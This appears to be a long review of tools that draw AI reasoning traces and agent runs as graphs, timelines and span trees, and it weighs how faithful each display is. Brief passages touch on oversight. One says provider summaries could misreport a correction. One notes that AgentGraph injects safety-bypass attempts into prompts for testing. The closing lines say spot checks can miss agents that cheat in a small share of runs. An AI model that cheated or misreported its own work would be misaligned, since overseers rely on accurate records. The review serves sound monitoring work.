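Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLM on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning from general knowledge, and MedClaim comes from medical exam questions. They compared ArgLLM with asking the model directly, asking it to reason step by step first, and asking only for its confidence in the claim. The table gives the share of correct verdicts for the two strongest models they tested, with one supporting and one attacking argument per claim.

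| | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | Confidence only | ArgLLM, neutral base score | ArgLLM, model's base score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, TruthfulClaim | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o mini, StrategyClaim | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o mini, MedClaim | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, MedClaim | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLM performs comparably with step-by-step reasoning, and the last column supports this. However, the last two columns differ only in the claim's base score. In the neutral version the base score is always 0.5, so the verdict depends entirely on the arguments. In the other version the model rates the claim directly, and the calculation starts from that rating before any argument is counted. Using the model's rating improved accuracy in 21 of the 22 combinations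 of model and claim set that Freedman and colleagues report for graphs of this size.

Adding the arguments to the model's opinion (the last column) raised accuracy over "confidence only" by less than half a percentage point on average across the same 22 combinations. The arguments carry some information, since 0.74 on medical claims is far better than guessing, but they seem to have added little that the models' initial opinions didn't already reflect. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may write more useful arguments.

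Later systems have changed parts of the design. *MArgE* (2025) combines arguments from several language models. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) allows any number of supporters and attackers in a single layer and adds "uncertain" as a third verdict. The third verdict avoids a problem in the two-verdict version, where Freedman and colleagues count a claim with a final strength of exactly 0.5 as false, but the rule in *MArgE* counts it as true. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) displays the graphs interactively, and its published example is the claim that Ukraine will join the EU before 2030. It can take the arguments from a document the user supplies, so a reader can check them against that document.

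*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) describes graphs in which each edge has its own weight. ArgLLM's scoring prompt combines an argument's accuracy and relevance into one number. For example, "B's unit price is lower" is entirely accurate but nearly irrelevant to the total cost, so a single score of 0.4 is hard to interpret. With weighted edges, the argument could have a strength of 1 and its link to the claim a weight of 0.4. The formula would give the same result, but a reader could see that the fact was right and gave the claim only weak support.

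### What stays hidden behind the scores

Freedman and colleagues describe the graph as a faithful explanation of the verdict, much as the rules in a decision tree explain its output. This is correct for the third stage, because anyone who has the graph and the formula can recompute the verdict with a calculator.

The choice of formula is open to dispute, though. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (2026) names four existing formulas, which can give different results. Suppose a claim with a base score of 0.5 has two supporters of strength 0.5 and one attacker of strength 0.9. DF-QuAD combines the supporters to 0.75, which is less than 0.9, so the claim ends at about 0.43. A rival formula, quadratic energy, adds the supporters to get 1.0, which is more than 0.9, so the claim ends just above 0.5. The reader needs to know which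 formula the software used, because the same claim in the same graph can come out false under one and true under another.

The first two stages are a much bigger problem, because the graph doesn't show why the model wrote these arguments or chose these scores. When the base score is neutral and there is one argument on each side, the formula only checks which argument has the higher score. A reader who wants to know why the claim is true learns only that the model gave one argument 0.8 and the other 0.4. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (2025) compares several ways of obtaining the scores. A better method could make them more accurate, but the graph still wouldn't give the reasons for them.

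An example from Freedman and colleagues shows how much the result can depend on base scores. The claim is that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument, that the works were controversial, gets a base score of 0.85. The attacking argument, which begins by mentioning a lack of access to precise historical records, gets 0.70, although missing records are hardly evidence that no ban existed. The claim's final strength is 0.75. Working backwards through DF-QuAD gives the claim a base score of about 0.71, so the two arguments together raised it by only 0.04. Nearly all of the final strength came from the model's initial score for the claim, which no argument in the graph explains.

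MYCIN's explanations did not have this gap, because it printed the rules that had produced the diagnosis. In ArgLLM, a model that favoured supplier A only because the instruction named it first could write a good argument for A and a weak one for B, then score them accordingly. One could check for this by swapping the order of the suppliers and asking for new arguments and scores, often enough to rule out chance. If the scores shifted towards B with all the prices unchanged, the order must have influenced them, even though the arithmetic in every graph was correct.

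## How is a model's written reasoning turned into a tree, graph or timeline?

ArgLLM prompts a model for arguments so that software can draw them. A reasoning trace, by contrast, has already been written, usually as one long column of text with no marked structure. To draw it, software has to split the text, label and group the pieces, infer how they connect, summarise them and lay out the result. Each step can add something that was not in the trace. ReTrace, the first example here, does all of them except infer connections.

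### Splitting and labelling

Felder and colleagues used traces from DeepSeek-R1, one of the few reasoning models that show users everything they write before answering. ReTrace cuts each trace at every line break and numbers the resulting steps. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then sorts the steps into groups and gives each group a short summary and one of twelve labels, which are arranged under four phases.

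| Phase | Labels |
|---|---|
| Problem definition | Rephrase, Define Goal |
| Initial solution | Decomposition & Execution, First Answer, Confidence Qualification |
| Refinement and verification | Pausing to Rethink, Correction, Re-examine, Try Alternative, Abandonment |
| Final decision | Stating Confidence, Preparing Output |

The phases come from a study of DeepSeek-R1 by Marjanović and colleagues, who checked them against human annotation. Under ReTrace's instructions, Gemini must assign every step to exactly one group, group only consecutive steps, and keep the phases in the order shown, though the verification phase may be empty.

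These rules keep the display in the same order as the text, but they also fix its structure in advance. If a model checks its answer, finds a mistake and starts over, the new attempt has to be placed under verification because the solution phase has ended. A ReTrace display therefore can't be evidence that models reason in four phases, since Gemini was required to find those phases in every trace.

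Gemini returns the numbers of the steps in each group, and ReTrace uses them to copy the original lines back in. This is sensible because Gemini may misdescribe a line but can't change the wording the reader sees. ReTrace also checks that Gemini's reply has the right format, but this doesn't show that the labels are right. Felder and colleagues don't report how often the labels match a person's.

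### The wallet problem

Felder and colleagues print a labelled trace for a school arithmetic problem. Betty wants a wallet that costs $100 and has half the money. Her parents give her $15, and her grandparents give her twice as much as her parents. How much more does she need? She will have $50 + $15 + $30 = $95, so she needs $5. In outline, the labelled trace runs as follows:

1. Define Goal: the model works out the three amounts.
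2. Decomposition & Execution: it adds them up to $95.
3. First Answer: it subtracts $95 from $100 and gets $5.
4. Pausing to Rethink: it announces a double-check.
5. Correction: it recalculates each amount and gets $5.
6. Correction: it rereads the wording of the problem, adds up the amounts again and gets $5.
7. Try Alternative: it writes 50 + 15 + 30 + M = 100 and solves for M, which is 5.
8. Stating Confidence: it thinks $5 is correct.

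The model made no mistakes and never changed its answer, but someone who read only the labels would think it had made two mistakes and fixed them.

The paper's table of labels defines Correction as fixing assumptions or calculations, and Re-examine as rechecking earlier work without progress. The second definition fits both groups much better. However, the instructions to Gemini define Correction more broadly, to include verifying a calculation or questioning an assumption, and reserve Re-examine for a model that is stuck on something it has already checked. Gemini's labels are therefore defensible under the definitions it received, but readers get a different definition.

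Asking several models to label the trace would not reveal this problem, because they would all follow the same instructions. The summaries help more than the labels here. The summary of the second "Correction" group begins with the model re-examining the problem's phrasing, and a reader who opens the group can see that the answer is still $5. For problems with a single numerical answer, ordinary software could compare the answers before and after each check and report a correction only if they differed.

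The first label is also doubtful. Working out that Betty has $50 and that her grandparents will give $30 is part of solving the problem, not of defining the goal. Splitting the text at line breaks probably contributed, because ReTrace can give each line only one label, and one line contains both the statement that Betty has only half the money and the calculation that half of $100 is $50. "Try Alternative" also overstates the difference, since the equation is the same sum rearranged.

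### Blocks, a timeline and no arrows

ReTrace offers two ways to view the labelled trace. Space-Filling Nodes shows the phases as four coloured blocks that fill the screen. Clicking a block enlarges it and reveals smaller blocks for the groups inside, and clicking one of those reveals the original lines. All four blocks start at the same size, however long the phases are, and Felder and colleagues acknowledge that this may give a false impression of the phases' importance.

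The Sequential Timeline shows phases in order from left to right, with each phase's width proportional to its number of steps. Phases vary a lot in length, so a short one may be easy to overlook even if it contains the decisive step.

The widths also depend on how the model laid out its text. In the wallet trace, the first recheck puts each amount on its own line, so it counts as several steps, though the same content in a single line of prose would count as one. In another of their traces, for a question that can be answered by subtracting 1410 from 1422, verification made up 88.3% of the steps. The model surely did a lot of repeated checking, but the exact figure also depends on the line breaks and on what Gemini labeled as verification.

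Felder and colleagues originally had a third display, a diagram of boxes joined by arrows. They tried all three prototypes on four experts, three in machine learning and one in visualization. One expert valued the arrows, but the others preferred the timeline's explicit order or the overview in the blocks. In dense traces the arrows crossed, and readers had to search the screen for the next box. Felder and colleagues concluded that the diagram offered no advantage over reading from left to right or top to bottom, and they left it out of their main study.

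Four people are too few to settle which display is best, but the decision makes sense for this kind of trace. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning rarely branches, so most arrows would only have pointed to the next passage, and position on the page already shows the order. Arrows would be more useful if they showed which earlier results a step relied on. In the wallet trace, for example, the sum in the second group uses the $50 from the first. Neither of ReTrace's displays shows these dependencies, and software would have to identify them before it could draw them.

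### Where the edges come from

Some edges record what a program did. In a search procedure, ordinary software prompts a model for several possible next steps, scores them and chooses which to continue from. Beam search, for example, keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions at each level and drops the rest. The software has a record of which step it continued from, so it can draw that edge without interpretation.

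A tree can look exactly like the result of a search without being one. Li, Shareghi and Collier (2025), in *ReasonGraph*, describe a web tool that draws six methods of reasoning. Four of them are sequential:

- Chain of thought is a single line of steps.
- Self-refine adds rounds of improvement to a first attempt.
- Least-to-most breaks the question into easier ones.
- Self-consistency takes a majority vote among several lines of reasoning.

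The other two, tree of thoughts and beam search, produce trees.

In ReasonGraph's published beam search example, someone asks how a journalist can become a book editor. The prompt tells the model to use beam search, explore several paths and score each node from 0 to 1. The model tags the nodes and scores in its reply, and ReasonGraph converts the tags into a diagram. Li and colleagues describe no separate program that generates and prunes the branches, so the model appears to have written the whole tree itself. The prompt also tells it to explore paths fully regardless of their intermediate scores, whereas a real beam search would use those scores to drop some paths.

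One path in the example includes a publishing course followed by an internship. Its three steps score 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8, for a total of 2.2, compared with 1.8 for a path that begins with freelance proofreading. The addition is correct but, as with ArgLLM's base scores, the diagram doesn't show why the model chose these numbers. The tree accurately shows what the model wrote and may be convenient for comparing suggestions, but it doesn't show that the model or any other program considered the alternatives before settling on one.

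ReasonGraph also has a mode for the long traces of reasoning models. Each node in this mode contains a step's name and a summary. Li and colleagues don't explain how the mode determines which nodes to connect.

Other systems infer the edges afterwards. *Mapping the Minds of LLMs* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses inferred graphs to analyse how models reason. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, which uses inferred edges to help people find errors. ReasonDiag splits a trace into sentences. GPT-5 then labels what each sentence does, such as planning or computing, and picks out those that contain a checkable claim. For each claim, GPT-5 receives the question and the reasoning so far and lists the earlier steps that the claim directly relies on. These dependencies become the edges.

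In the wallet trace, the edges into "she needs $5" would come from the $95 total and the wallet's price. These edges show which premises support that step in the written argument, but they don't show whether the model actually used them.

ReasonDiag's overview is an arc diagram with all the steps along a horizontal line. Red arcs above the line run from a faulty step to later steps that depend on it, and grey arcs below run back from expressions of doubt to the steps they refer to. A more detailed view lists section summaries on the left and shows the steps beside them as circles joined by lines. A green circle with a red border marks a step that seems correct in itself but depends on an error.

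These edges can reveal that an answer depends on an uncertain claim, which a timeline would not show. Chen and colleagues give the example of a DeepSeek-R1 trace for the question about the Yankee's at bats, which the team of agents studied by Epperson and colleagues also failed to answer correctly. Following the edges back from the answer led to a statistic that the model had introduced with phrases such as "but I'm not sure". Later steps restated the statistic as a fact, although the model had found no new evidence for it.

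Dense edges remain a problem, as they were in ReTrace's pilot. One person who tried ReasonDiag complained that when many lines cross, "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which".

| Display | What it places on the screen | Where the edges come from |
|---|---|---|
| ReTrace | Groups of lines | No arrows; the order comes from the trace and the grouping from a second model |
| ReasonGraph, six methods | Steps the model wrote | Requested from the model |
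| ReasonGraph, long reasoning | Summarised steps | Not explained |
| ReasonDiag | Single sentences | Inferred afterwards by GPT-5 |
| Landscape of Thoughts (described below) | Unfinished traces | No edges |

### How accurate are the graphs?

The figures for ReasonGraph are weak evidence of its accuracy. In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues report that the software reads nearly 100% of properly formatted replies correctly, but they give no sample size and don't say how often models fail to follow the format. The accuracy score of 4.9 out of 5 in the published version is a user rating that covers code quality as well as parsing.

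Chen and colleagues measured how well ReasonDiag detects errors. It checks factual claims against web sources. To check logic, it uses a language model to translate a step and its premises into formulas, and a program called Z3 to test whether the step follows from the premises. Ten annotators labelled the errors in 13 traces containing 1,171 checkable sentences. The table compares ReasonDiag with asking GPT-5 whether each sentence is wrong, using a published prompt. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are errors, and recall is the share of errors that the method flags. Both are averages over the 13 traces.

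| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 with a simple prompt | 0.43 | 0.66 |

ReasonDiag finds more of the errors, but in an average trace about seven in ten of its flags are false alarms. With a different prompt, GPT-5 did far worse than either (precision 0.05, recall 0.04), so the comparison depends heavily on the prompt's wording.

Chen and colleagues favoured recall because a person can dismiss a false alarm more easily than find an error the software missed. ReasonDiag therefore flags a factual claim if it finds no evidence either way, and Z3 rejects any step that depends on an unstated assumption. In the supplier example, Z3 would probably reject the step from "A's total is lower" to "choose A", because nothing states that the parts are equally good. A buyer might welcome that warning, but people and models often leave obvious premises unstated, so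 a check this strict is bound to raise many false alarms.

Mistaken flags also spread along the graph's edges, and 44% of all false alarms were on steps that ReasonDiag flagged only because they depended on another flagged step. One trace contained the claim that any sum of consecutive integers is the difference of two triangular numbers, where a triangular number is a sum such as 1 + 2 + 3. The claim is true; for example, 4 + 5 + 6 = 15, which is 21 − 6. But the fact-checker treated a web page about a related claim as a refutation, and 18 steps in a row were flagged as errors. Another burst of flags in the same trace covered 98 steps. ReasonDiag caught every real error in that trace, but only 8% of its flags were right.

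A reader who traces such a burst back to its source can dismiss all of it at once, and Chen and colleagues rightly count this as an advantage of drawing the edges. But it only works if the edges are right, which they did not measure. They cite an earlier study in which language models found 90% of the premises. Even if GPT-5 does as well on these traces, one premise in ten would be missing, and the 90% figure doesn't measure how many edges are spurious. A missing premise could also cause Z3 to classify a sound step as illogical.

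### Many traces on one plane

Someone comparing hundreds of traces can't open each one. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Landscape of Thoughts*, put them all on a single map instead, provided that the questions are multiple choice. Their software cuts each trace into sentences or similar pieces. After each piece, it measures how likely the same model would be to give each of the possible answers at that point. If an answer is n tokens long and has probability p, its distance from the unfinished trace is

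p^(−1/n),

so a likely answer is close and an unlikely one is far away. The software then divides the distances by their total so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the choices are supplier A and supplier B, each one token long. Before the trace includes the shipping charges, the model gives each a probability of 0.5. Both distances are 2, or 0.5 when divided by their sum. After calculating the totals, the model gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. The distances are now 1.25 and 5, which become 0.2 and 0.8 after the same division, so the trace has moved towards A.

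With five possible answers, each unfinished trace has five such numbers. A standard method called t-SNE reduces these to a position on a flat map, mainly by keeping close neighbours close together. Separate maps for traces that ended in right and wrong answers show where unfinished traces are most common at each stage. The maps have no edges and none of the traces' text, so they can't show which step went wrong.

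Unlike ReTrace's labels, the positions don't depend on a second model's judgement. They can also show things the trace leaves out. If a model already strongly favoured A before it saw the shipping charges, the totals it calculated later may have had little effect on its choice. The numbers wouldn't show why it favoured A, but they would give an inspector good reason to look further.

On 50 mathematical problems, Zhou and colleagues found that larger models moved towards the right answer faster. They also report that wrong traces settled early, in one case after 20–40% of the steps, while right ones usually settled in the last fifth. Yet wrong traces were also less consistent, meaning that the answer they favoured midway was less often their final one. These findings are hard to reconcile unless wrong traces tend to move from one wrong answer to another. Only 1.8% of wrong traces were close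 to the right answer midway.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a small program to predict from these numbers whether a trace will end correctly, and used its predictions to weight the votes when a model answers the same question several times. With 10 traces per question, the improvement seemed marginal. With up to 50 traces on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the weighted vote was over 65% accurate, against about 30% for an unweighted vote. But guessing would get about 50%, so the unweighted vote must have had some other problem, and the gap probably overstates how much the predictions help.

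### When providers show only a summary

Most of these methods need the full trace, which many users of commercial models never see. Chen and colleagues surveyed seven providers in March 2026, citing each company's documentation. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all showed summaries in their chat products. OpenAI and Google also provided only summaries through their APIs, which let other software use the models. DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral provided the raw trace in both their chat products and their APIs. According to Chen and colleagues, summaries are meant to make the reasoning more transparent without overloading readers or leaking sensitive parts of it.

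A summary may be all that a casual reader wants, but anyone who draws a display from it is using text that the provider has already partly split, grouped and labelled, in ways that nobody outside the company can check. ReTrace lets readers open a box and see the lines behind it. If those lines come from a summary, readers can check the label only against the summary, not against the original trace. If a summary of the wallet problem stated only that the model "verified and corrected" its calculation, readers could not tell that it had corrected nothing.

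Summaries are also likely to drop the small remarks that matter most to an inspector. If the trace in the supplier example included the sentence "The note doesn't say whether these charges include tax, so I'll assume they do," a summary could accurately say "compared the total costs, including shipping" and still leave out the assumption. A summary could also drop the "I'm not sure" in the baseball trace, and a display would then show a guess as fact.

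Chen and colleagues say that ReasonDiag can still analyze a summary of a model's reasoning, though in less detail, if the summary has dozens of steps or includes explanations. It would then check the claims in the summary and miss any error the summary left out. Landscape of Thoughts can't use a summary because it needs the model's probabilities for each answer, so Zhou and colleagues had to exclude GPT-4 and Gemini. ReTrace worked only with DeepSeek-R1. As a result, much of what researchers know about these displays comes from models with open traces and may not apply to the commercial models that most people use.

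## How is an agent's run recorded and drawn?

Developers can record most of what an agent does, even if the provider withholds the model's reasoning trace. Their own software sends the requests to the model and usually runs the tools, so it can record each operation as it happens. Displays of a run depend on this record, so they can't show anything it leaves out.

### From operations to spans

Instrumentation is code that makes a program record its own operations. A common form is a wrapper around a function, for example the function that sends a request to the model. Each time the program calls that function, the wrapper does the following:

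1. It notes the time, gives the operation an identifier and checks which recorded operation is already in progress. That operation becomes the parent.
2. It lets the function run as usual.
3. When the function returns, it notes the time again, along with any error and whatever inputs and outputs the developer has chosen to keep.

An agent's run is recorded as spans. All the spans in a run share an identifier, and each one except the first has a parent. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out that the recording software gives the parent links and model names a fixed structure, while the questions, documents and messages inside the spans are mostly free text. A program can therefore draw the tree of spans without interpreting any text, but labelling what happened in them is harder.

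OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises such records for all kinds of software. In April 2024 it formed a group to agree on names for generative AI, according to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026). With shared names, one display can read the records of many different agents. The conventions cover these operations, among others:

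| Name | What the span records |
|---|---|
| `chat` | One request to a model and its reply |
| `invoke_agent` | An agent's work on a task, including a sub-agent's |
| `execute_tool` | One use of a tool |
| `retrieval` | A search in a store of documents |
| `invoke_workflow` | One execution of a scripted workflow |

The span for a model call also has standard fields for the number of tokens, the reason the model stopped, the model the program requested and the model that replied. The last two can differ. In Greptime's example, a program requests GPT-4o and a particular dated version of it replies. This difference could matter to someone comparing two runs that should have been identical.

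When a tool runs on another computer, the agent's side and the tool's side may record their spans under different identifiers, which leaves an inspector with two unconnected trees. Many agents reach such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. The conventions now describe how the agent can pass its identifiers along with an MCP request, so that the tool's spans appear underneath the agent's.

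These conventions are not final. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026. On 21 August they still had the status "Development", with no official release. An earlier version renamed the attribute that identifies the model's provider, so a display that looks only for the new name would leave the provider blank for older records.

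### What the record leaves out

Payload logging records the content of an operation as well as the fact that it took place. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, instrumentation should leave out instructions, messages and model outputs unless the developer asks for them. Tool arguments and results are optional too. This content is often bulky or confidential, and storing it may be expensive or break privacy rules. Developers can attach it to the spans, which suits testing before release. For live systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing it separately, under stricter access, and putting only a reference on the span.

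With payload logging off, a record of the supplier run would still include the names of the agents and tools, the durations, the token counts and any errors. An inspector could see that a file-reading tool ran for a tenth of a second without failing. But the record would omit the file's name, which is an argument, and its text, which is a result. It would also omit the $60, the $95 and the main agent's request to the sub-agent. Such a record is good for finding out why a run was slow or where it crashed, but it is nearly useless for deciding whether A was the right choice.

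A tool without instrumentation has no span. Developers often run tools directly from their own code, and OpenTelemetry encourages them to add spans by hand for tools that automatic recording misses. If nobody had done this for the file reader, the timeline would have a short gap where it ran. The span before the gap might show that the model stopped to request a tool. With payload logging on, the note's text would also appear in the input to the next model call, because the application has to send the result back to the model. The trace would not show anything else the tool did, such as changing a file or contacting a website.

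The contents of a run's record also depend on where the recording happens. Some companies send all their model requests through a single program called a gateway. Wang, whose employer sells one, notes that a gateway can record all of that traffic but not the planning, searches and tool use that happen inside the application.

More detail in a log doesn't always help. Wang, Sun and colleagues treat permissions as a separate kind of information that a log may or may not contain. A log could include every word of an order an agent placed and still not record whether anyone had authorised the agent to place it.

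### One run, three drawings

Suppose that every tool in the supplier run has instrumentation and that payload logging is on. A call tree, which places each operation under its parent, would look like this:

- Main agent
  - Model call 1: asks for a sub-agent
  - Sub-agent
    - Model call 2: asks for a search
    - Search tool: returns the shipping charges
    - Model call 3: asks for the file writer
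    - File writer: saves the note
    - Model call 4: reports that the note is ready
  - Model call 5: asks for the file reader
  - File reader: returns the text of the note
  - Model call 6: recommends A

The file writer and the file reader are in different branches, and no line joins them.

On a timeline, each operation is a bar that starts when the operation started and is as long as the operation lasted. The main agent's bar might run from 0 to 20 seconds and the sub-agent's from 2 to 12, which is half as long. The file writer would be a very short bar at 9 seconds and the file reader another at 14, followed by the final model call. The reader ran after the writer, so it could have used the note, but it could also have used anything else that happened in the first 14 seconds.

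A data-flow graph links each output to the operations that received it:

1. The search tool returned the two charges, which went into model call 3.
2. Model call 3 produced the text of the note, and the file writer saved it as shipping.txt.
3. The file reader opened shipping.txt and returned its text.
4. Model call 6 received that text, together with the unit prices from the instruction, and produced the recommendation.

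Only the data-flow graph shows that the recommendation depends on the sub-agent's note. Suppose the main agent had opened last month's shipping note by mistake. The same operations would have run in the same order and taken the same time, so the call tree and the timeline would not change. In the data-flow graph, last month's note would lead to the recommendation and the sub-agent's note would lead nowhere. An inspector could find the mistake in the other two drawings by opening both file operations and comparing the file names, but she would first have to suspect it.

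OpenSearch's *Agent Graph & Path* describes a tool that shows the same run as a graph, a tree and a timeline. Selecting an operation in one view highlights it in the others. The graph's arrows run from parent to child rather than tracing the flow of data, so it contains the same links as the tree. The timeline adds information about which operations were slow and which ran at the same time.

### What the edges mean

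| Edge | Evidence for it | In the supplier run | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called by | The parent recorded in the span | The main agent started the sub-agent | Whether anything used the sub-agent's result |
| Came before | Start and end times | The search finished before the file reader started | Whether the two had anything to do with each other |
| Used the output of | A match between an earlier output and a later input | The file reader opened the file that the writer had saved | Whether the output made any difference |

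"Called by" comes closest to showing a cause, because the sub-agent would not have run if the main agent hadn't started it. But it can't show that the sub-agent's result affected the recommendation. Often it doesn't even connect a tool call to the model call that triggered it. In the examples from Greptime, as in the tree above, the tool call and the model call are both children of the agent, so only their order suggests that one led to the other.

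"Used the output of" is weaker evidence of influence when the step using the output is a model call. A file reader returns whatever is in the file, so a different note would have produced a different result. A language model usually receives the whole conversation so far with each request, so a strict data-flow graph would link every earlier message to model call 6, including any that the model ignored. The edge from the note to the recommendation shows that the note was in the model's input, but the note may not have affected the choice.

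Finding out what caused a recommendation requires an experiment. Someone could swap the two charges in the note so that B is cheaper, then repeat the final model call several times with everything else unchanged. If the recommendation usually changed to B, the note must have influenced it. Some debuggers make such tests easier by letting a person edit a run and resume it. The test would still not show how the model used the numbers, because that happens inside the model's computation.

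### Working out which step used what

Spans contain parents and times but usually no direct record of which earlier output an operation used. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, reconstruct these links from a finished log. Their graph has two kinds of node, tool calls and pieces of data, and shows the provenance of each piece. The software first collects the strings that identify each output, such as a filename, a web address or a storage number. It then draws an edge from output eⱼ to a later call aᵢ if

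K(eⱼ) ∩ refs(aᵢ) ≠ ∅ and j < i,

where K(eⱼ) is the set of identifying strings for the output of call j, and refs(aᵢ) is the set of references in the arguments of call i. In the supplier run, "shipping.txt" identifies the file writer's output and appears in the file reader's arguments, so the rule finds the link.

The rule is less useful when information passes through a model. Suppose the agent went on to place an order, using a tool with the arguments "supplier A" and "$460". The note contains 60 and 95 but not 460, because the model worked out the total itself, so there is no exact match. The link from the note to the order is the one a buyer would care about most. (If the agent only wrote a recommendation, that step would fall outside the graph's tool calls altogether.)

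AgentTrails therefore also looks for weaker evidence, such as shared values and search terms, and stores those matches as candidates. A language model can then propose changes to the graph. The software rejects any change that refers to a missing node, runs backwards in time or breaks the graph's format, but a false link could still pass all three checks. The graph distinguishes exact matches, candidates and the model's changes so that an inspector can tell which edges to doubt.

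A language model can also draw the whole graph. *AgentGraph* (Wu, Cho and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes software that cuts a long log into overlapping windows, has a model extract a small graph from each, and merges the results. Every node must be an agent, a task, a tool, an input, an output or a human. Edges also have types, such as "uses", which links an agent to a tool; "next", which puts tasks in order; "produces", which links a task to its output; and "consumed by", which links an input to the agent that receives it.

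One picture therefore mixes calls, order and data flow, although the reader can tell them apart by type. The paper lists no relation from a task's output to a later task that uses it, so the shipping note could appear once as the sub-agent's output and again as the main agent's input, with no edge to show that both are the same file.

AgentGraph links each node and edge to the numbered lines of the log that support it, and a button highlights those lines. The paper calls these passages of text a "trace span", though they are not timed operations. The links are a good safeguard against items the model invented, but they don't help with items it overlooked, because there is nothing to click on.

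AgentGraph can also run experiments, which give better evidence of causes than the edges in its graphs. It reconstructs prompts from the graph and sends altered versions to a model, for example changing the gender or race of the person described or adding an attempt to bypass the model's safety rules. It then estimates which parts of the system account for the changes in behaviour. Because the prompts are reconstructions and the user chooses which model to test, the findings may not apply to the original run. The paper is a demonstration and does not report the graphs' accuracy or any user study.

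*Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ACL conference, describes software that records scientific agents' tool calls, code executions and other events and adds them to a directed graph in real time. A scientist could notice a failed step before the agent builds further work on it. However, a live graph cannot show later steps. Nine seconds into the supplier run, a viewer would see that the note existed but not whether anything would use it. Experts with backgrounds in AI, neuroscience and biology tried the display on complex research tasks and reported that it improved their understanding of what the agents did. That is encouraging, but people can feel that they understand a run better without catching more of its errors.

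### Comparing runs of the same task

An agent may succeed at a task once and fail the next time, because a language model's output is partly random. A developer with several such runs wants to know where they diverged. Comparing them line by line doesn't work well, since step 7 of one run may correspond to step 12 of another, or to no step at all.

AgentTrails aligns runs by what their tool calls did. It compares two calls on features such as the tool's name, the form of the inputs and outputs, the neighbouring nodes in the provenance graph and the original data from which the call's inputs came. Each comparison m gives a similarity sₘ between 0 and 1, and the overall similarity is the weighted average

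S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … ,

with weights that add up to 1. Similar calls from different runs become one node in a joined graph, and an edge is thicker if more runs support it.

Suppose the main agent read the new note in four out of five supplier runs and the old one in the fifth. The joined graph would have a thick edge from the new note and a thin one from the old, so the exception would be easy to spot. But the exception could be the only run worth trusting, for example if its sub-agent had looked up the charges and the other four had guessed them.

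Wu, Castelo and colleagues demonstrate AgentTrails on two examples. In a physics problem, the graph showed several constants feeding into one intermediate value, which two later calculations then used. In a task about sets of genes, they joined the three runs with the highest scores. The best run went fairly directly from the data to the result, while the other two made extra calls off that path. The researchers suggest removing such calls, but three runs can't establish that the extra calls lowered the scores. They have also marked 234 true links by hand in 10 runs. They call the first results promising but give no accuracy figures. They report no user study and have not yet tested the method on very long runs, which packages such as Transect are designed to handle.

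Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *InconLens*, align runs by what the agents have found out, regardless of how they did it. They call each milestone an information node. In the supplier task, one might be "has the shipping charges". InconLens is for systems in which one agent, the orchestrator, directs the others, and it suggests milestones in four steps:

1. It extracts the orchestrator's messages, which contain less clutter than those of the other agents.
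2. It converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and marks a boundary wherever two neighbouring messages differ by more than a set amount.
3. A language model summarises each stretch between boundaries, and the software merges similar summaries.
4. The developer renames, splits, merges or deletes the suggestions.

A language model then judges which milestones each run reached. The main view is a Sankey diagram, in which bands flow from left to right between milestones and a wider band means more runs. Green bands show successes, red bands show failures, and orange bands show runs that failed at first and then recovered. Selecting a band shows the actions of each run in parallel rows, and from there the developer can open the original log.

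Ignoring how an agent obtained its information makes very different runs comparable, but it can hide what an inspector is looking for. A sub-agent that guessed the shipping charges might reach the same milestone as one that looked them up, and the two runs would share a green band. The difference would appear only in the actions or the log. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the judgements about milestones may also be wrong.

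In the InconLens case study, a developer examined five runs in which a team of agents had to rebalance an investment portfolio. None of the runs finished the job. Some failed because an agent couldn't find the right files. Others got stuck looking up market prices. The parallel rows showed agents in these runs searching the web repeatedly, while more successful runs switched to writing a script that fetched the data. The log showed that the searching agents got stuck because websites had begun to demand proof that the visitor was human. This diagnosis was useful, and the developer needed every level of the display to reach it. But she had helped design InconLens, so she was not a typical user.

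Five other people with experience of such systems, none of whom had worked on InconLens, then tried it on the same portfolio task in sessions of about 70 minutes. They rated its mental demand at an average of 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 7. One of them, who had previously spent hours comparing logs line by line, said the failed runs were now visible immediately. The study had no group working from plain logs and did not count the faults people found, so it gives only an impression of the time saved.

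## How do reviewers inspect runs of millions of tokens?

A developer who doubted something in the InconLens display could read the original log, but some runs are far too long for that. Pilditch and colleagues used their package, Transect, on an AI research run that generated almost 13 million tokens. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is nearly 10 million words, or about four months of full-time reading.

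CAISI warns that spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating. If an agent cheats in 1% of runs, for example, a reviewer who reads 20 runs chosen at random has an 18% chance of seeing a case.

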